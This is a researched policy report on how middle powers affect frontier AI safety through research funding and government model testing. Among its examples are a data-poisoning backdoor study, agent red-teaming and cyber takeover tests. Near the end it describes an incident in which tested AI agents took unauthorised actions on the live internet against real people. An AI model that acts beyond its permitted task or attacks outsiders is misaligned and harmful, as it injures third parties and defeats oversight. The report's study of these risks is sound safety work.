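# How countries outside the United States can affect AI safety

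## Which countries outside the United States matter for frontier AI, and how could they affect it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, because its makers trained it on a very large amount of text and other data instead of programming it for one job. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London but belongs to an American company.

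AI models developed in the United States also pose risks to other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to attack computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. These arise when a developer trains the model, and carry over to every product that runs on it. The Canadian or Australian government can regulate the products its citizens use, but a company in another country trains the model, and the government can neither license nor tax that company, as Schwab and colleagues put it.

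Competition makes the problem harder. In a capability race, companies or states build more capable AI faster than they otherwise would because they fear falling behind. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and a government may similarly worry about losing ground to a rival state. This fear can keep them all from slowing down, even if they would all prefer to.

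### Where the developers, chips and researchers are

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so who has computing capacity ("compute") is a rough guide to who can train one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million), but all five laboratories have American owners.

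The national figures are just as lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and production data to estimate, in October 2026, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together had roughly 18%. The American share is also growing. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the same data, the United States received 60 to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

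Press articles often use a different split. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect gives the United States roughly 75% of global capacity, China 15% and the EU about 5%. The first two figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used public information on about 500 AI supercomputers up to March 2025. Its summary gives no EU figure, but NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* attributes "under five per cent" to Epoch's analysis of the same kind of data. The split is a fair account of early 2025, though the EU figure is the least well documented, and Pilz and colleagues think their data covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. The customs-based figures are newer and cover far more chips, and they suggest that China's share is nearer 10% than 15%.

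China's total compute is the most uncertain of these figures. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working from Epoch's data on verified systems, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Smuggling is one reason. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate would be about a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate calculations that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, but describes the number as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. If it is roughly right, all of China has less than twice the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

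A chip's location does not determine who controls it. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that compute is abroad. The Emirati company G42 is building a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that it will run with American partners. According to NDTV, the Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider. A country can host a data centre without developing frontier AI itself, but hosting gives its government some influence over power, land and permits, and possibly over who rents the machines.

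Europe's position is easy to overstate for the same reason. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent's AI data centres will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while OpenAI alone reported 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier.

Researchers are more widely spread than chips. The United States still has more of them than any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. AI World found that 2025 authorship at NeurIPS, a leading research conference, was concentrated around Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, with others at institutions elsewhere in Asia and in Europe and Canada. A middle-sized country is therefore in a much better position to contribute expertise than computing power.

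### Why China counts as a racer

Only China is close enough to the United States in frontier AI for Americans to fear losing a race to it. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* put the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from a ranking in which users choose between two models' answers, which is a weak test of the hardest skills, and the models have changed since. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a harder comparison, a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

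The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese developers are about six and a half months behind American ones. The institute would expect a lead of about thirteen months, given an American advantage of roughly sixteen to one in training compute. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's government rejects the accusation. A gap of months is short enough for American companies and officials to cite China as a reason to hurry. No other country is close to either of them. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Poleg's chart, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models.

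This report discusses China mainly as a government whose conduct other countries would like to affect, not as one of the countries whose influence it examines.

### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Here the term means a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, expertise, supplies or diplomatic standing that developers and great powers must take into account. Schwab and colleagues use a similar definition and add a numerical test. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from California's law on frontier AI.

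Britain is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind's head office and many of its researchers are in London, so on a literal reading of the test Britain might not qualify as a middle power. But the laboratory operates within Google, which owns the chips and divides them between DeepMind and its other businesses. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that, in Stanford's count of notable models for 2025, Google released twelve and Britain produced one, so nearly all of Google's models must have been counted as American. It seems right to treat Britain as a middle power with an unusual asset, because a frontier laboratory's staff live and work under its law, while the parent company that pays for the training is in California.

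France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere. Both companies train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their compute put both below the line of 10²⁶ operations. That line is not very high. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could in theory have reached it in about sixteen hours, though a real training run uses only some of a company's chips and runs them well below their peak. A company below the line is therefore far from the frontier, and may still be far from it after crossing. France's status could change, because Epoch AI's list of planned sites includes a one-gigawatt French campus, due in 2028, with Mistral as a user and chips equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. That is slightly more than Anthropic had in December 2025, though the leaders will presumably have far more by 2028.

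The EU makes law for its 27 member states and controls access to a very large market, so it acts as one power in rule-making. Research budgets and most diplomacy remain with its members, so France or the Netherlands counts separately in those areas. The EU's influence comes from its customers, since it builds very little frontier AI. Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, counts one European model among 64 leading large language models.

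The Anglosphere here means Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, which are English-speaking countries with close political ties to one another and to the United States. Britain, Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), matters most in the following sections. The Korea Times article describes a network of such institutes, managed from Britain, that also includes the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. New Zealand is not in it. Ireland takes part only through the EU, but as the only EU member of the five, it also votes on EU law.

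### Safer or slower

A government may want to make frontier AI safer or to slow its development, and the two aims require different decisions by different people. Making a model safer means changing how its developer trains, tests or guards it. The developer might remove information about dangerous biology from the training data, or fix a weakness that outside testers found, and could do so without delaying the next model. Slowing development means delaying that model through a pause, a smaller training run or a limit on chips.

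Outside governments can ask for safety measures more easily than for a slower pace, because a company can often adopt a safety measure without losing its place in the race. One estimate puts China six and a half months behind, so Chinese developers could overtake American ones if only the Americans stopped for a year. They might not, because the Institute for Progress estimates that they would be about thirteen months behind if they did not copy American models, and during a pause there would be no new ones to copy. Nobody knows how much that would slow them down, and few politicians in Washington would want to take the risk. An outside government that asks the United States to slow down will need to address what China would do.

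The two aims also affect each other. Thorough testing may delay a release. Miailhe argues that a slowdown should come first, because it would give time to build independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, shared monitoring of incidents and checks against secret development. Research that makes models more reliable can also speed up development, because reliable models are easier to sell and the extra revenue pays for larger training runs.

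Other countries have six main routes to either result.

| Route | What the government does | Decision it hopes to change | Who takes that decision | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Pays for work on how to understand, test and control models | Which safety problems researchers work on, and which methods developers then adopt | Researchers, then technical leaders at frontier developers | Safer |
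| Testing | Has its safety institute examine a model, often before release, and report the faults | Whether to repair the model, add safeguards or delay the release | The developer's management | Safer |
| Rules | Sets legal conditions for selling a model in its market | Whether to change the model everywhere, treat that market separately or leave it | The developer's executives and lawyers | Safer |
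| Debate | Makes arguments, or passes laws, that Americans notice and take up | Whether the United States regulates its own developers | Congress, state legislatures and the White House | Either |
| Diplomacy | Convenes states, drafts terms and offers ways to check compliance | Whether the two leading powers accept shared limits | The American and Chinese governments | Mostly slower |
| Economic pressure | Withholds supplies or access to its market | How much computing capacity to build, and on what conditions | Developers' boards and the two governments | Slower |

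Countries can use research funding, testing and rules to influence a developer without the US government's help. Countries that use debate or diplomacy must first persuade politicians, who must then act on the companies, so these attempts can fail at more points. But debate and diplomacy are the routes that could lead to binding limits on the American developers as a group. Few countries can apply economic pressure, because they would need to control something that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a step in chipmaking.

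Countries can also work together. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that no country can be completely self-reliant in AI, and that middle powers should form small coalitions based on what each does well. Miailhe proposes that they pool research institutes and computing budgets for shared work on safety. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants something closer to a third bloc. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that in September 2026 he called for India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment so that the world depends less on the United States and China.

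Macron's proposal suggests an option missing from the table, which is for a government to build its own frontier developer. The government could then set the company's safety standards directly. However, Keynes mentions a cost of roughly €800 billion over three years for the EU to build a frontier model, and she treats the idea as a daydream. If the money did produce a competitive company, it would also add another competitor to the capability race.

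## How much do these governments spend on AI safety research, and what has it produced?

Funding research is the easiest of the six routes to start on, because it requires no new law, no access to a company's models, and no agreement with the United States or China. Britain has the largest programme, Canada and Germany have recently promised a large sum to a single laboratory, and Australia spends little. Most of this funding is so recent that there is much more information about where it went than about what it has produced.

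### What each government has promised

Britain spends most of its AI safety research money through UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the institute until the summer of 2026. It planned to give the institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four, which was meant to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the extra money, but if the institute spends it by 2029/30, its budget for those four years will be 50% larger. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the increase came after OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure to act.

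The budget pays for the institute's own researchers, its tests of new models and its grants to outsiders. The first grants gave twenty projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI could disrupt financial markets, healthcare and transport, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, which had £5 million for work on misuse and on attacks against AI systems.

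The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on alignment, or how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The partners include Canada's and Australia's safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 per grant.

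The AI Security Institute also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, *The Alignment Project*, published by the institute, described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to make other academic grants. It is too early to say whether the Treasury's extra money will revive the second round.

Britain's other large programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system's output through only if it came with a mathematical proof of safety. Mathematicians would first describe a system such as an energy network, and what counts as safe in it, precisely enough for a computer to check. A non-profit organisation would then get £18 million to develop the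 machine learning, and other teams would try the result in real industries. Nine teams began preparing those trials in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA then cancelled the £18 million award and the next stage of the industrial trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency projected, and that the agency could no longer assume dangerous models would stay out of public hands. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can download an equally capable model without one. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct, and it funds eight projects that apply these tools to cybersecurity. By December 2026, a later version of *Safeguarded AI* also invited more teams to build secure software in eight-week stages,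 with a separate team trying to break what they built.

This may well be a better use of the money, but it has moved the programme away from frontier developers. One new project is about containing AI agents, and developers could use that work directly. Another protects code on Android devices, which would make phones harder to attack regardless of what AI developers do.

Canada's research programme is broader and less concerned with frontier models. The federal government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run the outside research of Canada's AI safety institute. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the programme began with known and emerging risks and left aside the longer-term possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. Two of its largest projects,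 on AI in the legal system and on languages in which AI works badly, are worthwhile but have little to do with whether a frontier model can escape control.

The national strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). It is unclear whether this is in addition to earlier commitments.

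Canada's biggest commitment is to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. In September 2026 Canada announced C$150 million for it and Germany €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Together that is about six times the Alignment Project, and it all depends on one laboratory's approach. (Canada is also putting up to C$1.6 billion into Cohere, but that is support for a national AI company.)

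Australia's AI safety institute has A$29.9 million over four years. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that only A$3.5 million of this was for the financial year then under way, and that independent senator David Pocock had asked why the institute had so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. *Supercharging our AI safety institute now could make all the difference* (2026), by Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, warns that the institute may be too small to contribute much to international testing.

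The EU, Singapore, Japan and South Korea also fund safety research. Comparable figures for them are hard to find, so the calculations below leave them out and understate what governments outside the United States spend.

### How much has reached researchers

An announced sum is the most a government intends to spend. The government then has to award the money to particular projects and pay it out as the work proceeds. The £66 million for UK AISI is a planned figure, and DSIT warned that its plans would not necessarily match the final accounts.

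The Alignment Project pays its grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report reaching agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. In March 2026 the British AI minister still described it as a fund distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). If the average grant lasts two years and is spent evenly, researchers would have received about a quarter of that, or £7 million, six months after the awards.

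Canada's figures show how easy it is to confuse money awarded with money spent. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) describes C$2.4 million as "deployed" on twelve projects in 2025. Ten were one-year grants of C$100,000 each, announced in June (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). The other two were research networks with C$700,000 each over two years (University of Waterloo, *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety*, 2025). These add up to exactly C$2.4 million, so the figure includes both years of funding for networks that were only announced that November. "Deployed" must mean awarded, and the amount spent by the end of the year was presumably much smaller.

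In February 2026, CIFAR announced further awards of C$165,000 each to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, for one year with a possible second (CIFAR, 2026). Eight more projects, on social science and the humanities, shared just over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Including earlier awards, CIFAR had given about C$4.1 million to 24 projects by March 2026, or 15% of the C$27 million. Some of the rest will pay for running the programme, and most will probably go to later rounds.

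| Programme | Announced | Awarded or allocated | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m for 2025/26, £240m for the next four years, then another £120m | Annual budget for staff, tests and grants | Growing, under a new ministry |
| Alignment Project | £27m, including money from companies and foreign partners | Over £27m to over 60 projects | Closed; a similar round in 2026 unlikely |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mathematical tools, nine early trials, eight cybersecurity projects | £18m award cancelled; open to new cybersecurity proposals |
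| CIFAR research programme | C$27m | About C$4.1m to 24 projects by March 2026 | Running |
| LawZero | C$150m from Canada, €100m from Germany | One recipient | Announced in September 2026 |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9m over four years | A$3.5m in one financial year | Starting up |

Political changes can slow this work further. In July 2026 a new British government abolished DSIT and gave its responsibilities to a larger ministry. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, was worried that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

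### How a grant could change a model built abroad

Suppose a Canadian grant pays two researchers for a year, and they find a change to the training process that makes a small, freely available model less likely to deceive its users. They publish a paper and the code. An engineer at a developer in San Francisco reads the paper and tries the method on one of the company's own models. It still works, it adds little to the cost of training, and the model is no worse at writing software. The company uses the method in its next model without the Canadian government having to persuade or compel anyone. Everyone who uses that model benefits, including people in Canada.

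A company that fears falling behind will readily adopt a free safety method, and may adopt one that adds 1% to its computing bill. It is much less likely to accept one that makes its model noticeably worse than a rival's. Public funders can't change that competition, but they can pay people to look for methods that companies would adopt despite it.

The chain can break in several places:

- The research fails, as much good research does.
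- It succeeds too late. On Tarassenko's count, a two-year project lasts for six generations of models, and the weakness it set out to fix may have disappeared or changed.
- Nobody at a developer reads the paper, or it comes without code that others can run.
- The method works on a small model and fails on a large one.
- It works on a large model but costs too much.

If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of going well, about 3% of projects would change a frontier model, or about two of the Alignment Project's 60 grants. The 50% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why a programme can be worthwhile even if most of its projects change nothing, and why a funder should try to improve the later steps as well as the research.

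Governments can make companies more likely to use their research by involving developers early. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the Alignment Project, so their staff have some reason to follow its results. UK AISI has also hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who know which methods a company could use and whom to send them to. But involving developers may also draw researchers towards the questions that companies already want answered.

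When a company adopts a research result, outsiders may never find out. Developers publish only part of how they train their models, and they don't have to say when they borrow an idea from a paper. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be in a field like medicine, where regulators and doctors would know which treatment a patient had received.

### What the research has produced so far

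The clearest finished result is a large study of data poisoning that UK AISI's own staff ran with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and published in October 2025. Ministers cite it in answers to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Data poisoning means slipping doctored documents into the text a model learns from, for example to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with different quantities of poisoned text. About 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

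The result was a surprise because researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would become harder as models grew. It gives developers a reason to check their data more carefully. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and all of them were far smaller than frontier models. Anthropic took part in the work, so at least one developer knew the result from the beginning. The minister's answer doesn't cover whether Anthropic or anyone else then changed how they filter data.

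Narayan also mentions a study in which people attacked AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The study found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in uses such as finance, healthcare and customer support. A developer can repair a specific weakness fairly quickly, so this kind of research may improve products sooner than new training methods do. But we can't tell from the number of vulnerabilities how many the companies fixed, or how many of the fixes lasted.

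The institute has also released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. DSIT (2026) calls it an "international reference point", though the department is describing its own institute's product. Still, a shared tool avoids most of the obstacles between research and its use, since a company can adopt it without changing how it trains its models.

The projects funded by the Alignment Project are still at the planning stage. One grant went to LawZero for Scientist AI, a system in which one part proposes explanations and the other checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the researchers train the checker to have as little drive to act on its own as possible. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. If this works, a developer could in principle use it to supervise a more conventional model. A company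 would be much less likely to replace its whole product with such a system, and it is not yet clear how well a cautious checker can judge a model more capable than itself.

Another grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Their alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could in theory work out how likely each kind of solution is and steer training towards the better ones. The grant pays for a test at a larger scale. Developers could easily try the method because it replaces one component of their existing training process, but they would need good evidence before risking an expensive training run on it.

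There does not yet seem to be a documented case of a frontier developer changing a model because of a grant from one of these programmes. This is unsurprising for the Alignment Project, which made its awards less than a year ago. With so little track record, the case for spending more rests mainly on how small the field is and how plausible the mechanism is.

### How large is £27 million?

The Alignment Project's £27 million would fund about 180 researchers for one year, or 60 teams of three. This assumes that each researcher costs £150,000 a year, including salary, computing and university overheads.

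The answer depends heavily on the assumed cost of a researcher-year. CIFAR's C$100,000 grants each support up to two postdoctoral researchers, and at that rate the Alignment Project would buy around 1,000 researcher-years. That is surely too many, because C$50,000 per researcher leaves almost nothing for computing or senior staff. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million, or about £660,000 for each of them. At that rate, the project would buy only 41 researcher-years, though the institute's budget also covers grants, administration and model testing. Between 100 and 250 researcher-years seems reasonable.

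Nobody publishes a complete figure for spending on safety research, so this total is a rough estimate. At $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's budget is about $88 million a year, and Safeguarded AI adds about $20 million if ARIA spreads the programme's money over four years. The Canadian and Australian programmes add perhaps $5 million. The largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Together, these come to about $125 million.

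Spending on companies' own safety teams is the biggest unknown, and the figures used here are guesses. If frontier developers employ 300 to 1,000 safety researchers at $1 million each per year, including computing, they spend $300 million to $1 billion a year. Worldwide spending on safety research would then total roughly $425 million to $1.1 billion a year, excluding American government spending, smaller charities and the new money for LawZero. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would equal between 3% and 8% of that total.

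The Alignment Project's £27 million is tiny compared with spending on AI infrastructure. Bell Canada's planned data-centre hub in Saskatchewan is a C$52.5 billion investment, according to Gowling WLG, or about a thousand times as much. The largest American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure in 2026. Even if the total were only $500 billion, £27 million would be about 0.007% of it.

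The second kind of comparison shows how companies and investors set their priorities, and people often quote it as evidence that safety research is neglected. But a government deciding whether to spend another £10 million needs to know what that money would add, which depends mostly on how much safety research already exists. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising questions, leaving later researchers with harder or less important ones.

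Suppose the value of safety research grows with the logarithm of total spending on it, so that each doubling adds the same value. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to total spending. An extra £10 million would be worth about 2.6 times as much if the world spends $425 million a year as it would if the world spends $1.1 billion. This model leaves out infrastructure spending, which could still matter indirectly by bringing dangerous models sooner and leaving less time for research.

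The Alignment Project's list of applications may be the best evidence of what more funding would achieve. The project funded 60 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, and a larger budget would have gone to the best of the other 41. If reviewers thought that most of those 41 were nearly as good as the winners, there is a strong case for more money. If they found a sharp drop in quality after the sixtieth, there are too few researchers with good ideas, and it would be better to spend on training people first.

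### Would the companies have paid anyway?

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding. A government that pays for work a developer was about to do only saves the developer money. This is a serious possibility in AI safety, because frontier developers have their own safety teams and good commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. OpenAI was willing to put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, so it evidently had money for outside research.

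The British funders try to avoid paying for research that would have happened anyway. The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that every ARIA programme must similarly aim at something unlikely to happen without the agency. But applicants have a strong incentive to claim that their work depends on the grant, and officials have few ways to check.

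DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money draws in an average of two pounds of private research spending, which suggests that public funding generally adds to private effort. But that average covers all of British science, and an AI developer's decisions about safety may be quite different from a drug company's decisions about biology. The Alignment Project grew by £12 million after its launch as new partners joined, but some of them might have spent the same money on alignment elsewhere.

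The strongest reply is that companies have little reason to pay for results that help all their rivals equally. A general theory of how to supervise AI systems gives no advantage to the company that funds it, especially once it is published. The Alignment Project's grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, looks like an example. Developers are less likely to neglect work that makes their next product more reliable. Government funding therefore probably supports much work that would not otherwise happen when it goes to theory or to research that might embarrass the companies, and less when it goes to engineering close to their products.

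A funder could measure this fairly cheaply by asking the 41 shortlisted teams that received no funding what happened next. Additionality is low if most of them found the money elsewhere and did the same work, and high if most dropped the idea.

### Can outsiders do useful work?

Companies also have the most capable models and nearly all the computing power, so outside researchers may study problems that the most advanced models no longer have, or miss problems that appear only in those models. Much alignment research requires looking inside a model or retraining it, but a university team can usually only send questions to a commercial model and read the answers.

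Governments can reduce the disadvantage. The Alignment Project offers its researchers computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from scientists at the AI Security Institute. The institute claims on its *About* page to have priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing resources, far more than a university department could buy. It also has early access to leading models for its tests, although its grant holders don't necessarily get it.

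Mathematicians and economists can develop theory without training a large model, and the data-poisoning study found something important using fairly small ones. Limited computing power is a much bigger obstacle for research on new training methods. Silverstein and Ganguli may show that their optimiser works at the scale a grant can pay for, but only a developer can find out whether it works in a frontier training run. Outside researchers are more useful for producing ideas and early evidence than for proving that a method is ready to use.

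### What if safety research speeds up AI?

The Stanford project also illustrates a problem, which is that companies are often attracted to safety results by the same features that help them compete. The project's researchers will test whether a technical change can make training faster and more predictable and improve the model's performance. If they succeed, developers will have a strong reason to adopt the method, but faster training would also let them build more capable models sooner.

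Safeguarded AI has a similar difficulty. ARIA hopes that mathematical proofs will let people use AI without supervision where it currently needs it. That would make any given use safer, but it would also bring AI companies more revenue to spend on training.

A funder can reply that companies already spend far more on making models capable, so a small public grant is unlikely to speed up development much but could noticeably help the small field of safety. This argument is persuasive for most projects, but less so for a general improvement in training, because one good idea could save every developer money on every model it trains, even if the research cost little.

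Public funders should judge projects by how much of their benefit is specific to safety. Methods for detecting backdoors or for spotting when a model is deceiving its users do little to make the model more capable. A better optimiser clearly does more, so before funding its further development, a public funder should be satisfied that the added control justifies faster progress in capabilities. Funders shouldn't refuse all such work, because even developers racing each other might adopt a method that makes models both easier to control and cheaper to train.

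## Does testing by government institutes outside the United States change the models?

Testing can affect models more directly than research funding does, because an institute examines a particular model and can tell its developer what is wrong, sometimes before release. Developers have repaired their safeguards after tests by UK AISI. But there seems to be no public case of a company delaying or withholding a model because of a foreign institute's findings, and UK AISI has no power to require this.

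### How a test works

A company first has to agree to the test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot legally compel anyone to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. A company can therefore choose which models to share and how long before release to share them.

The testers work under conditions that ordinary customers don't get. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes testers giving models access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. With every filter on, they would learn how often the model refuses a dangerous request, but not what it could do for someone who got past the filters.

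The institutes run two kinds of test, which call for different responses. A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as taking over a company's network. If it can, there is no single fault to repair, so the developer has to decide whether to limit who can use the model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. A safeguard test measures whether the filters stop a user who asks for dangerous help. A failure is a specific weakness that the developer can often fix without changing the model's release date.

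The developer decides what to do about the findings. The institute also publishes some of its results and briefs British ministers, but ministers have no power to stop a release either. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

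Other countries have much the same arrangement. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

### What UK AISI found in 2026

Several of the AI Security Institute's results this year concern cyberattacks. One kind of test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

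Each of these exercises tests a skill on its own, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The institute also has a second simulation called "Cooling Tower". The results below come from the institute's reports and, for the April averages, from The Decoder.

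| Model | Reported | Full takeovers of "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

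With only ten attempts, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones". The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that simulation before.

The scores may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do. The April tests had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving when the models reached it. But taking over a simulated network doesn't show that a model could do the same to a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

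The May results also matter for access agreements. The AI Security Institute notes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimates, so a single test before the first release may soon be out of date. Developers have since released more capable models, so the May scores are now more useful for showing how quickly the ability grew than for measuring what the most capable models can do today.

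On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems. Testers had given AI agents a single cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events, so at least some runs involved more than one.

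About 8% of the runs went wrong. This figure doesn't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off some filters, set a task that called for hacking, and used the same challenge in every run. It also combines results from all the models, so it doesn't show any differences between them. But nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders, and a test that only recorded whether they solved the challenge would have missed this behavior.

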